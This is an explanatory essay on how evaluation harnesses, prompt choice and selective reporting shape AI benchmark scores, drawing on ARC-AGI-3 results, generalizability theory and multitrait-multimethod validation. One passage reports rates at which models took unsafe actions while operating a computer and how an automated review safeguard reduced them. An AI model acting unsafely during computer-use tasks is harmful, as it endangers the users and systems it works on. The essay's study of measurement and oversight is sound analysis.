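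Chollet's distinction is sensible, but it doesn't establish the headline claim that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 came from the Semi-Private set, which ARC Prize does not publish. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, so the public set was probably easier. The two models also ran with different settings, and ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

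The common harness may not have been neutral. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If it did, the official tests put OpenAI's model at a disadvantage.

### One model in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran it on the Semi-Private set in two harnesses. The *Standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter* uses the provider's context management features, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The scores below are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last column is the difference between them.

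| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper. At maximum effort, the adapter run cost $17,332 and the Standard run cost $26,098. On games the model solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

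The gap between the adapter and Standard scores grows from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort, so adding a constant wouldn't convert one score to the other. The adapter score doesn't determine the Standard score either, since the model scored 98.4% in the adapter at both xhigh and medium effort, but its Standard score was 59.3% at xhigh and 38.6% at medium.

Some of the gap between GPT-6 Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and 100% could come from wasted moves in games that the model finished. Because of the squaring, a model that completed every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would score roughly 63%.

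According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, which supplies all the information a player needs, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the context features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Its published testing policy now allows both harnesses, with a separate, labelled result for each.

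Another way to judge the harnesses is to compare them with the conditions for human players. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, and they attempted about nine games per session. They had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

People do remember what they were thinking a moment ago, though, and July's official harness kept GPT-5.6 Sol from doing so. On this point the comparison with humans supports OpenAI's settings, but it doesn't support every addition to a harness. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code, and the model built solvers and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no comparable tools.

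### The comparison that mixed the harnesses

OpenAI's launch table listed GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness with two changed settings. The older models' scores came from the official harness, so the table compared a model that had retained reasoning and compaction with models that lacked OpenAI's version of either.

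Many outlets repeated the 99.9% and the 7.8% without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says its own launch coverage did too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which is still a gain of almost 55 points. Comparing each model by the method that suits it would also require GPT-5.6 Sol's adapter score on the Semi-Private games. Its 38.3% on the public games suggests that score would be well above 7.8%.

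The same launch post includes a fixed-method comparison. To measure how often models cause harm while operating a computer, OpenAI ran its own models and Anthropic's in a generic harness, "for a fair comparison", without the protections built into OpenAI's products. GPT-6 Astra did something unsafe in 2.4% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. With AutoReview, one of those protections, the rates fell to 1.8% and 4.3%, narrowing the gap from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. The smaller gap matters more to a customer who has AutoReview switched on, but it is a weaker measure of the models on their own.

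By late November 2026, other providers' models scored very high on ARC-AGI-3 too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, although ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that either harness may have produced a result. GPT-6 Astra's family appears at 99.95%, which fits its adapter run and is far from its Standard score.

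The list therefore doesn't show how much an adapter helps Google's or Anthropic's models. If their new scores also came from adapters, the leading models now score so close to the maximum that the benchmark barely separates them. The list also keeps GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%, so a reader who compares the listed scores will be comparing results from different harnesses, as the press did.

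### When one system gets more tuning

Testing each system by the method that suits it is fair only if equal effort went into finding each method. Developers know their own models best and have the most to gain from a high score, while an outside evaluator who tests several models may spend only an afternoon looking for a method for each.

Claude Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the testing method can matter. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, report that the model scored 99.95% in their harness. The harness turns the game grid into text and saves the current board and a log of past moves as files, so the model can search the log and write scripts to test its ideas. TNW reports that the model also went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia.

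If each model gets its best reported score, GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 70 points over Claude Opus 5 disappears. But this comparison is also unfair, because the Strands Agents figure is the vendor's own and the harness let Claude Opus 5 run code, which GPT-6 Astra could not do in the adapter.

An elaborate harness can also do badly. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of the agent OpenClaw with memory and code tools scored 5.2% on the public games. DreamTeam, a system of six cooperating agents, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. ARC Prize's own harness, deliberately built with as much human intelligence as possible, scored 95.3%. The entries may use different models, so the harness may not account for the whole spread. But the results do show that a low score with one sophisticated harness is not necessarily the model's limit.

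Smaller adjustments can decide a close ranking. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message, similar to part of its instructions in Codex, telling it to avoid unnecessary test files, reuse existing code and aim for clean work that a project could accept. The footnote about the message applies only to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main set, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%. A message that raised GPT-6 Astra's score by another half a point would have moved it from third place to first.

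### How choosing the best method inflates a score

Publishing the highest score from several methods overstates a model's performance, even if the evaluator searches honestly. Suppose an evaluator tries ten harnesses that are equally good for a model whose true score is 60%. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, which is about what one would expect for a score near 50% from a single run on 100 tasks.

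A harness picked in advance would score 60% on average. But the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best-scoring harness is expected to score about 7.7 points too high. The evaluator would typically publish nearly 68% and credit a harness that is no better than the other nine.

The real figure is usually smaller because the harnesses share the same tasks. Part of the 5-point error comes from which hundred tasks are in the benchmark. If those tasks happen to be easy for this model, all ten scores rise together. Only the errors that differ between harnesses affect which one scores highest.

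If a fraction *r* of the error variance is common to all the harnesses, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). The table gives the expected inflation for independent errors and for errors that share three-quarters of their variance, where the inflation is half as large.

| Harnesses tried | Independent errors | Three-quarters of variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
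| 5 | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 11.2 points | 5.6 points |

Inflation is also smaller when one harness really is better than the others, because the evaluator will then often choose it on merit. Averaging several runs of each harness reduces the error from chance within a run.

Choosing among reasoning efforts has the same effect. OpenAI reports the maximum score at any effort. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at the highest effort, by a wide margin over most of the others, so that choice probably reflects a real advantage. In the adapter, the scores from low to maximum effort all fall between 98.0% and 99.9% and don't rise steadily with effort. TNW reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The difference is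 only 1.3 points and may be due to luck.

The launch scores kept changing after publication. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the post and found five altered figures, some for rivals' models and not all in GPT-6 Astra's favour. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call it *benchmaxxing* when a developer reruns an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the version of the model, the harness and the run. Both could be true, because ordinary variation lets a developer raise a score by choosing among reruns.

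### Separate tasks and equal budgets

Evaluators can remove this inflation by choosing a harness on one set of tasks and scoring it on a separate set. They can try as many harnesses as they like on the first set, because one that did well there by luck is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the second. In the example above, the chosen harness would have an expected score of 60% on the second set.

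ARC Prize already has suitable sets of games. People can tune their systems on the public ones, and the foundation keeps others back for scoring. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports state-of-the-art scores only on its Semi-Private and Private sets, to reduce the risk that systems have been fitted to the tasks or previously exposed to them.

OpenAI showed in July that retained reasoning and compaction helped GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on Semi-Private games with the same kind of settings, which still produced a large gain. The gain is therefore unlikely to come from fitting the public games.

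The results in Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* call for more caution. Agno, which sells agent software, had a GPT-5.6 agent take notes on what it learned while playing and then use them, and reports a score of 100%. A smaller model, Gemini-Flash, scored 37.33% without notes and 96.42% with the stronger model's notes. Agno wanted to show that one model can pass on what it has learned to another, and the results support that. They don't show how well either model would handle an unfamiliar game, because the notes came from the same games that Agno then scored.

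A hidden set protects against inflated scores only while developers don't tune to it. If they submit a system, see its score, change the harness and submit again, they are choosing the best of several methods on the hidden tasks too. Evaluators can slow this by limiting submissions or adding new tasks.

Equal budgets address a different problem, the advantage of searching more. If two developers each try ten harnesses, and their errors are about the same size, both best scores are inflated by about the same amount, so the inflation cancels on average in a comparison, as a shared method effect does. If one developer tries ten and the other tries one, the first gains up to 7.7 points in the example without having a better system. Equal budgets still leave both scores inflated, so evaluators who want to know how many tasks a system can solve need separate scoring tasks.

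An equal budget is hard to define. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $358,500 in total, which few independent evaluators could spend on every model. A limit on money would allow more runs in the adapter than in the Standard harness, because the adapter is cheaper. A limit on the number of harnesses would not account for how much work went into each one. A developer may also have worked for months to fit its harness to its model before the official count begins, and an outside evaluator cannot measure that work or match it for a rival's model.

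## The case for sampling many methods and measuring their effect

Some evaluators doubt that a single harness or prompt should decide a comparison. In Li and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but lost to it in the three other configurable harnesses. If an evaluator had used only one of these harnesses, the winner would have depended on which one they chose. Reporting only each model's best score would have left out the other six scores.

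The alternative is to treat harnesses and prompts as a sample from a larger population. The evaluator runs every model under several of them, averages the scores, and estimates how much the ranking depends on which ones were sampled. On this view, the four harnesses are a sample of the many that Li and colleagues could have used, and the average ranking is worth reporting only if it would probably hold in a new sample.

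### From essay markers to harnesses

The statistics for this come from educational testing. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced *generalizability theory* in the 1960s and described it in full in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard later account, and his short introduction, *Generalizability Theory*, explains the ideas through a hypothetical writing test.

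A student's essay mark depends on how well the student writes, on the essay topic and on who marks it. The researcher first chooses the object of measurement, here the student, and then names the conditions that could have been different, here the topic and the marker. These conditions are called *facets* in the theory. The researcher must also decide which other topics and markers would have been acceptable substitutes. Brennan calls the full set of acceptable topics and markers the universe of admissible observations.

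The researcher first runs a generalizability study, or G study, which collects marks across a sample of topics and markers and estimates how much of the variance in the marks comes from students, from topics, and from markers who are harsher on some students than on others. The researcher then runs a decision study, or D study, which uses those estimates to predict how dependable the marks would be with more topics or more markers.

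For AI systems, models correspond to students, tasks to topics, and harnesses or prompts to markers. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three styles of prompt (a plain prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates looking up documents) as samples from a universe of common prompting strategies. NIST applies the same idea to questions, distinguishing benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the broader universe of similar questions.

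Some facets can be fixed rather than sampled. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats questions and prompts as random draws but temperature as fixed, because people choose a temperature deliberately and rarely want to generalize to other temperatures. Messing counts different harnesses as different prompts, since a harness sets the system prompt, the tools and the agent's loop.

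### The coefficient for ranking models

Splitting a score into a model effect, a method effect, an interaction and noise leaves out one thing that matters here, which is that some tasks suit some models better than others. Once the evaluator has estimated the variance of each part, written σ², a single formula gives the dependability of a ranking:

coefficient = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/tasks + σ²(model×harness)/harnesses + σ²(residual)/(tasks×harnesses)]

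The numerator is the variance between models that would persist across tasks and harnesses like those in the sample. The denominator is that variance plus the variance from anything that could change the models' relative standing by chance. Each of these error terms shrinks as the evaluator averages over more draws, because independent errors partly cancel. The residual is the remaining error, including run-to-run chance and any advantage a model has only on a particular task in a particular harness.

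This is the *generalizability coefficient* for ranking models, and it runs from 0 to 1. At 0.8, four-fifths of the variance in the models' average scores reflects lasting differences between them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coefficient also equals the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and the scores they would average over the whole universe.

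The formula leaves out σ²(harness) and σ²(task) because they cancel when all the models get the same harnesses and tasks. An evaluator who wants to know the absolute level of a score has to include them.

Percentage scores bunch together near 0% and 100%, which makes AI models look more alike than they are. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by fitting their statistical model to individual passes and fails on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

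### Why more tasks stop helping

Suppose σ²(model) and σ²(model×harness) are both 1, so that models differ about as much as a harness's effect varies from model to model. Let σ²(model×task) be 10 and the residual variance 40, since success on a single task is a poor guide to a model's general ability. The table shows the coefficient for these invented numbers.

| Tasks | One harness | Four harnesses |
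|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With one harness the coefficient can't exceed 0.5, because the formula doesn't divide σ²(model×harness) by the number of tasks. Every new task repeats the same bias towards the models that suit the harness. Four harnesses raise the ceiling to 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8, and nine raise it to 0.9. With 400 runs per model, an evaluator gets a coefficient of 0.47 from 400 tasks in one harness and 0.69 from 100 tasks in each of four harnesses.

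Hardy and colleagues prove the general result. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the coefficient approaches

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×harness)/harnesses]

Under the same formula, a fixed method can be the better choice. If σ²(model×harness) were only 0.05, a single harness would allow a coefficient of up to 0.95, and the money would be better spent on more tasks. Evaluators can't know which case applies without testing at least a few models in more than one harness.

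The ceiling also depends on the object of measurement. For a buyer choosing between complete products, a good fit between model and harness is part of what the product offers, so σ²(harness) and σ²(model×harness) count as real differences:

system coefficient = S / [S + (σ²(model×task) + σ²(harness×task) + σ²(residual))/tasks], where S = σ²(model) + σ²(harness) + σ²(model×harness)

If σ²(harness) is 1 and σ²(harness×task) is 10, then 100 tasks give a coefficient of 0.83 for ranking systems, compared with 0.40 for ranking models on the same tasks in one harness. For systems, adding tasks pushes the coefficient towards 1, because every remaining error term shrinks with the number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast on real leaderboards, with estimates from 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and from 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

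### Deciding what to buy

A D study helps evaluators spend a limited budget where it reduces error the most. Messing tried this on AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which judge models decide whether an answer is unsafe. With 141 answers and three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

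He then projected the error of other designs. Using three prompts and three judges for each answer would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one prompt and one judge, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Repeating the same call is the default way to make a score look more precise, but here it would have barely reduced the error.

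On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the best use of the budget in the projections was instead to add questions until the pool ran out and only then to add prompts. At larger budgets, this gave about half the error of running every question once with a single prompt. MMLU has no judge, and differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, compared with 2.7% for all the prompt terms together.

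These projections concern the precision of a score, so they include effects that would cancel out when models are ranked. For example, a harsh judge lowers absolute safety scores but doesn't necessarily change which model comes first.

Averaging over several methods also gives developers less room to choose one that favors their system. Messing estimates that designs guided by his framework narrow the range available for gaming a benchmark by roughly 43%.

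### Three models in three harnesses

Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, with models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model. To test this, they ran a small experiment with GLM-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination of model and harness twice.

The minimal harness keeps the whole history of a run in the model's context, up to about 200,000 tokens, and does nothing when a tool fails. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves the five most relevant ones, shows the model fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the model's work after each step, detects when the model is repeating itself, and can return to an earlier point in the run. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

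| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

A different model ranks first in each harness. GPT-5.4 leads in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one.

To split the variation, we first subtract the overall mean of 58.1 from each harness's mean, which gives −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1. Squaring these differences, adding them and multiplying by three (for the three models) gives 150.1. The same steps for the models' means give only 5.1. The squared differences of all nine scores from the overall mean add up to 171.4, which leaves 16.3 for the interaction and noise.

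| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 150.1 | 88% | 2 | 75.0 |
| Model | 5.1 | 3% | 2 | 2.5 |
| Interaction and noise | 16.3 | 9% | 4 | 4.1 |

Even three equally good models would have slightly different means, because interaction and noise affect the averages. Generalizability theory corrects for this by subtracting the mean square for interaction and noise from the mean square for models and dividing the result by the number of harnesses. The estimate of σ²(model) is then (2.5 − 4.1)/3, or about −0.5. A variance can't be negative, so the convention is to set the estimate to zero, which makes the ranking coefficient zero too.

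Chance and how well each model fits the harness could together explain the differences between the three models' averages, so the grid gives no dependable ranking of these models. It also doesn't show that they are equally good, because an estimate from three models is very imprecise.

Zhang and colleagues instead summarise the grid with a ratio of 7.80. They divide the variance across harnesses, averaged over models (18.48), by the variance across models, averaged over harnesses (2.37). Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that the interaction between model and harness enters both averages. In this grid it contributes 1.81 to each, so only 0.56 of the 2.37 comes from overall differences between the models.

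The ratio is also a poor guide to whether a ranking is reliable. All three models improved with each richer harness, and most of the 88% reflects this shared improvement, which cancels out when the models are compared. The ranking is at risk because the interaction's 9% is larger than the models' 3%.

### How much the grid can bear

The models were almost bound to have a small share because Zhang and colleagues picked ones with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). That choice fits the paper's claim, which covers only models of similar strength, but finding small differences between models chosen for their similarity isn't strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the leaderboard's scores depend on harnesses, so similar scores don't establish that the models are equally capable.

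Zhang and colleagues built the harnesses, by contrast, to vary widely, from minimal to full on the features they expected to matter. This is a sensible way to test whether those features help, but a sample that deliberately includes an agent with no error recovery will show more variance than a random sample of the harnesses people use.

The paper counts six changes in ranking among nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on gaps of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 tied in one run of the minimal harness and differed by a single task in the other. The same happened with GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness.

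The clearest reversal is between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.1 trails by 2.5 points in the improved harness and leads by 5 in the full one. Rerun noise is unlikely to explain this 7.5-point swing, because the two runs of each combination have totals within one task of each other. But two runs are too few to estimate noise well, and their agreement is surprisingly close given how much single-run scores varied in Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus's study, even on the full 500 tasks. Rerunning the same 100 tasks also can't show whether GLM-5.1 would gain as much from the full harness on a different 100.

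The result is best read as a demonstration that an interaction can outweigh the differences between closely matched models. The experiment needs repeating with more models and with harnesses that the experimenters did not design. Cost needn't prevent this for tasks of this size, since all 1,800 attempts together cost $216.

### Two designs and a disclosure card

The grid is a *factorial design*, in which the evaluator tests each of several models with each of several harnesses and reports how the scores vary. Zhang and colleagues accept this design as the alternative to using one locked harness for every model.

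The smallest factorial design they allow is two models in two harnesses, with the tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules held constant. The evaluator would report the scores, the two kinds of variance, their ratio, the number of reversals, and a statistic comparing the interaction with the noise. A two-by-two grid can reveal a reversal, but it measures the interaction with only one degree of freedom, so it is weak evidence of how large the interaction is in general.

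Zhang and colleagues also require the harnesses to differ in some way that should affect performance. This avoids a grid of near-identical harnesses, which would make a ranking look more reliable than it is, but it also means that the grid isn't a random sample. They acknowledge that the interaction statistic describes only the harnesses in the grid, and that an evaluator who samples from a larger population should estimate σ²(model×harness) instead.

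Under either design, they want every submission to include a *Harness Card* describing the configuration in seven layers. The right-hand column shows the settings of the full harness in their experiment.

| Layer | What the evaluator discloses | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, its limits on time and steps | Docker container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
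| Tools | Available tools, their descriptions, how errors appear | Task-relevant tools, short descriptions, structured errors |
| Context | How much history the model sees, and how the harness summarises or retrieves it | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, five retrieved steps |
| Scheduling | Rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and going back | Three attempts, return to any of the last three checkpoints |
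| Observability | Logs and checkpoints that the evaluator keeps | Full logs, ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Checks on the output and on the agent's own work | Self-checks, full validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions and points where a human must approve | Approved list of tools |

The card is a checklist and doesn't explain how to build a harness. In OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, the new model had retained reasoning and compaction, and the two older models did not. Both settings belong in the context layer, so a card for each model would have made the difference clear.

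Even when such a difference is disclosed, it takes an experiment to measure its effect on the score in points. The minimum fields also don't explicitly include the memory cap, which affected Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Which harnesses belong in the sample?

Nobody has a list of all the harnesses an evaluator might reasonably use, so evaluators can't sample them at random the way a pollster draws names from an electoral roll. They choose harnesses that are popular, free or easy to connect, and the variances they estimate depend on that choice. Critics can fairly say that the coefficient describes an arbitrary collection of software.

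The objection has force even within Zhang and colleagues' grid. The table shows the same calculation with one harness left out at a time. The last column is the coefficient for ranking models by their average over the remaining harnesses.

| Harnesses included | Harness share | Model share | Interaction and noise | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 88% | 3% | 9% | 0 |
| Minimal and improved | 80% | 12% | 8% | 0.30 |
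| Minimal and full | 89% | 7% | 4% | 0.39 |
| Improved and full | 71% | 4% | 25% | 0 |

The coefficient is low in every row, so no choice among these harnesses produces a dependable ranking. But the share for interaction and noise ranges from 4% to 25%, depending on which harness the evaluator leaves out. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence among their open questions. They want a principled measure of how far apart two configurations are, because without one the variance across harnesses depends on an unstated choice of population.

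The choice of models matters just as much. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Across four kinds of task, the model accounted for an average of 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and reruns for 18%. On tasks that involved finding facts in long patient histories, the variance across harnesses was 0.64 times the variance across models. When they kept only three of the five models, the ratio rose to 1.45, so the harness appeared to matter more than the model.

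The harness looks minor when a study covers a wide range of models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from the small GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. After they adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who compared only close rivals. Each model also ran in just two harnesses, and comparing overall gaps doesn't measure how model and harness interact, so it can't show whether two similar models would swap places if the harness changed.

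Estimates of σ²(model×harness) are also shaky because they draw on so few harnesses. Of the nine benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues took from Princeton's HAL leaderboard, six had results from only two harnesses, and the other three had results from three. They pool information across benchmarks and report wide margins of uncertainty, but two harnesses are too few to represent a large population, whatever statistical method is used.

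Defenders of sampling can answer that every comparison assumes some population of methods. A D study requires the evaluator to name that population, which a leaderboard with one harness leaves unstated. Someone who disagrees with the choice can then drop a harness and recalculate, as in the table above. Messing similarly advises using the framework as a diagnostic tool and not as a mechanical rule, because his recommendations depend on which prompts and judges the pilot study includes.

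The right population of harnesses also depends on who will use the result. A company that has approved only four harnesses for its staff can treat those four as fixed, so the interaction no longer counts as sampling error. The four-harness ceiling of 0.8 then no longer applies, and with enough tasks the company can find out which model is best on average across those four, though the result won't extend to other harnesses. Safety evaluators need the highest score a model reaches in any harness, so an average over any population is the wrong figure for them.

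Evaluators also have to decide whether a bad harness belongs in the sample. In Wang and colleagues' study, the ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with one Qwen model, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced a scorable answer. Including ZeroClaw penalises the model for a harness few customers would tolerate, but excluding it because the model did badly with it would let evaluators choose the result.

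Messing requires all the variants in a sample to measure the same construct. He would hold the task, answer format, reasoning level and scoring mode constant, and he treats a request for step-by-step reasoning as a separate part of the design because it might change what the test measures. *Knowledge without Wisdom*, by contrast, puts plain and step-by-step prompts in the same sample. Harnesses are even harder to fit to Messing's rule because they often differ in the tools they offer and in how much reasoning they let the model keep. If two harnesses test different abilities, their average score mixes those abilities, and a low coefficient may reflect the models' different strengths rather than poor measurement.

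## The case that a change of method changes what is measured

Averaging scores over several harnesses or prompts makes sense only if they all measure the same ability. Some researchers think a new answer format or set of instructions can make the same benchmark test a different ability. If they are right, using the best method for each model could mean comparing scores for different abilities.

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 of its questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model refused 666 of them, and the scoring rule counted each refusal as a wrong answer, so it could not have scored above 33.4% however much it knew. The score reflects knowledge when a model answers every question, but here it mostly reflects which questions the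 model will answer.

Anyone who reads the answers will notice the refusals, but will find it harder to notice that some models are simply better at multiple choice than others, because each answer looks normal. Psychologists had a similar problem with personality tests, and in the 1950s two of them found a way to detect it.

### Several concepts, each measured in several ways

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a "trait-method unit". If classmates rate a child's honesty, the rating depends on both the child's honesty and how classmates rate people in general. A single test can't separate the two. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure several traits by each of several methods and put the correlations between every pair of scores in a table, called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

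In AI testing, models take the place of people, and concepts such as reasoning that of traits. A high correlation between two benchmarks means models that do well on one also do well on the other. If a method raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount, the matrix of correlations doesn't change, so it only detects methods that favour some models over others.

*Convergent validity* means that scores for the same concept agree even when the methods differ. *Discriminant validity* means that scores for different concepts don't agree as closely. Campbell and Fiske turn these ideas into four requirements, the first for convergent validity and the rest for discriminant validity:

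1. Scores for the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. Those correlations should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses.

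Few tests of the time met the third requirement. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 within the classmates' ratings, while the same trait measured in the two ways correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The low reliability of the association test, 0.28 to 0.42, partly explains the weak correlations, because an unreliable test can't correlate strongly with any other measure. But a study of laboratory animals, which used more reliable measures, also showed a strong method effect. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest.

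### Reading a small matrix

Suppose an evaluator tests many models on reasoning and on refusing harmful requests. The evaluator measures each concept once by multiple choice and once through written answers that a judge model grades. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Refusal, multiple choice | Reasoning, judged | Refusal, judged |
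|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.55 | (0.90) | | |
| Reasoning, judged | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.90) | |
| Refusal, judged | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | (0.90) |

The two reasoning scores correlate at 0.30, which is above zero and above the 0.10 for scores with nothing in common. They therefore pass the first two requirements. They fail the third, because scores that share only a method correlate at 0.55. If we knew how the models ranked on multiple-choice reasoning, we could predict their ranking on multiple-choice refusal better than their ranking on judged reasoning. (The fourth requirement needs at least three concepts.)

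We can also estimate how much the concept and the method contribute to the scores. Assume that every score is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all four scores, one for the concept, one for the method and a remainder. Assume also that each part has the same variance in every score. The correlation between two scores is then the share of variance they have in common. The common part accounts for 10% of the variance, the concept for 20% (0.30 − 0.10), the method for 45% (0.55 − 0.10) and the remainder for 25%.

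Someone who favours sampling many methods would average the two reasoning scores. This helps a little, raising the concept's share from 20% to 31% and lowering the method's from 45% to 35%. The objection is that the method's 45% isn't necessarily error. It may be a lasting skill, such as ruling out wrong options, that some users need and others don't, and averaging would hide that skill.

Campbell and Fiske make a similar point about personality questionnaires. One researcher may want to remove the effect of people's tendency to agree with any statement, while another may want to measure that tendency.

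Campbell and Fiske treat the independence of methods as a matter of degree, so a change of method need not always create a new test. If every rewording of a prompt did, no two scores would be comparable. Agreement between methods is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. Rewording a prompt slightly therefore tests reliability, while replacing multiple choice with judged written answers is much closer to a test of validity.

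### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 tested abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested safety properties such as bias and refusal. Each model answered up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, with no worked examples in the prompt. Papers often describe only loosely what their benchmarks measure, so the researchers sorted the benchmarks into eleven concepts themselves. Where they could, they used the categories of HELM, a large benchmark study from 2022.

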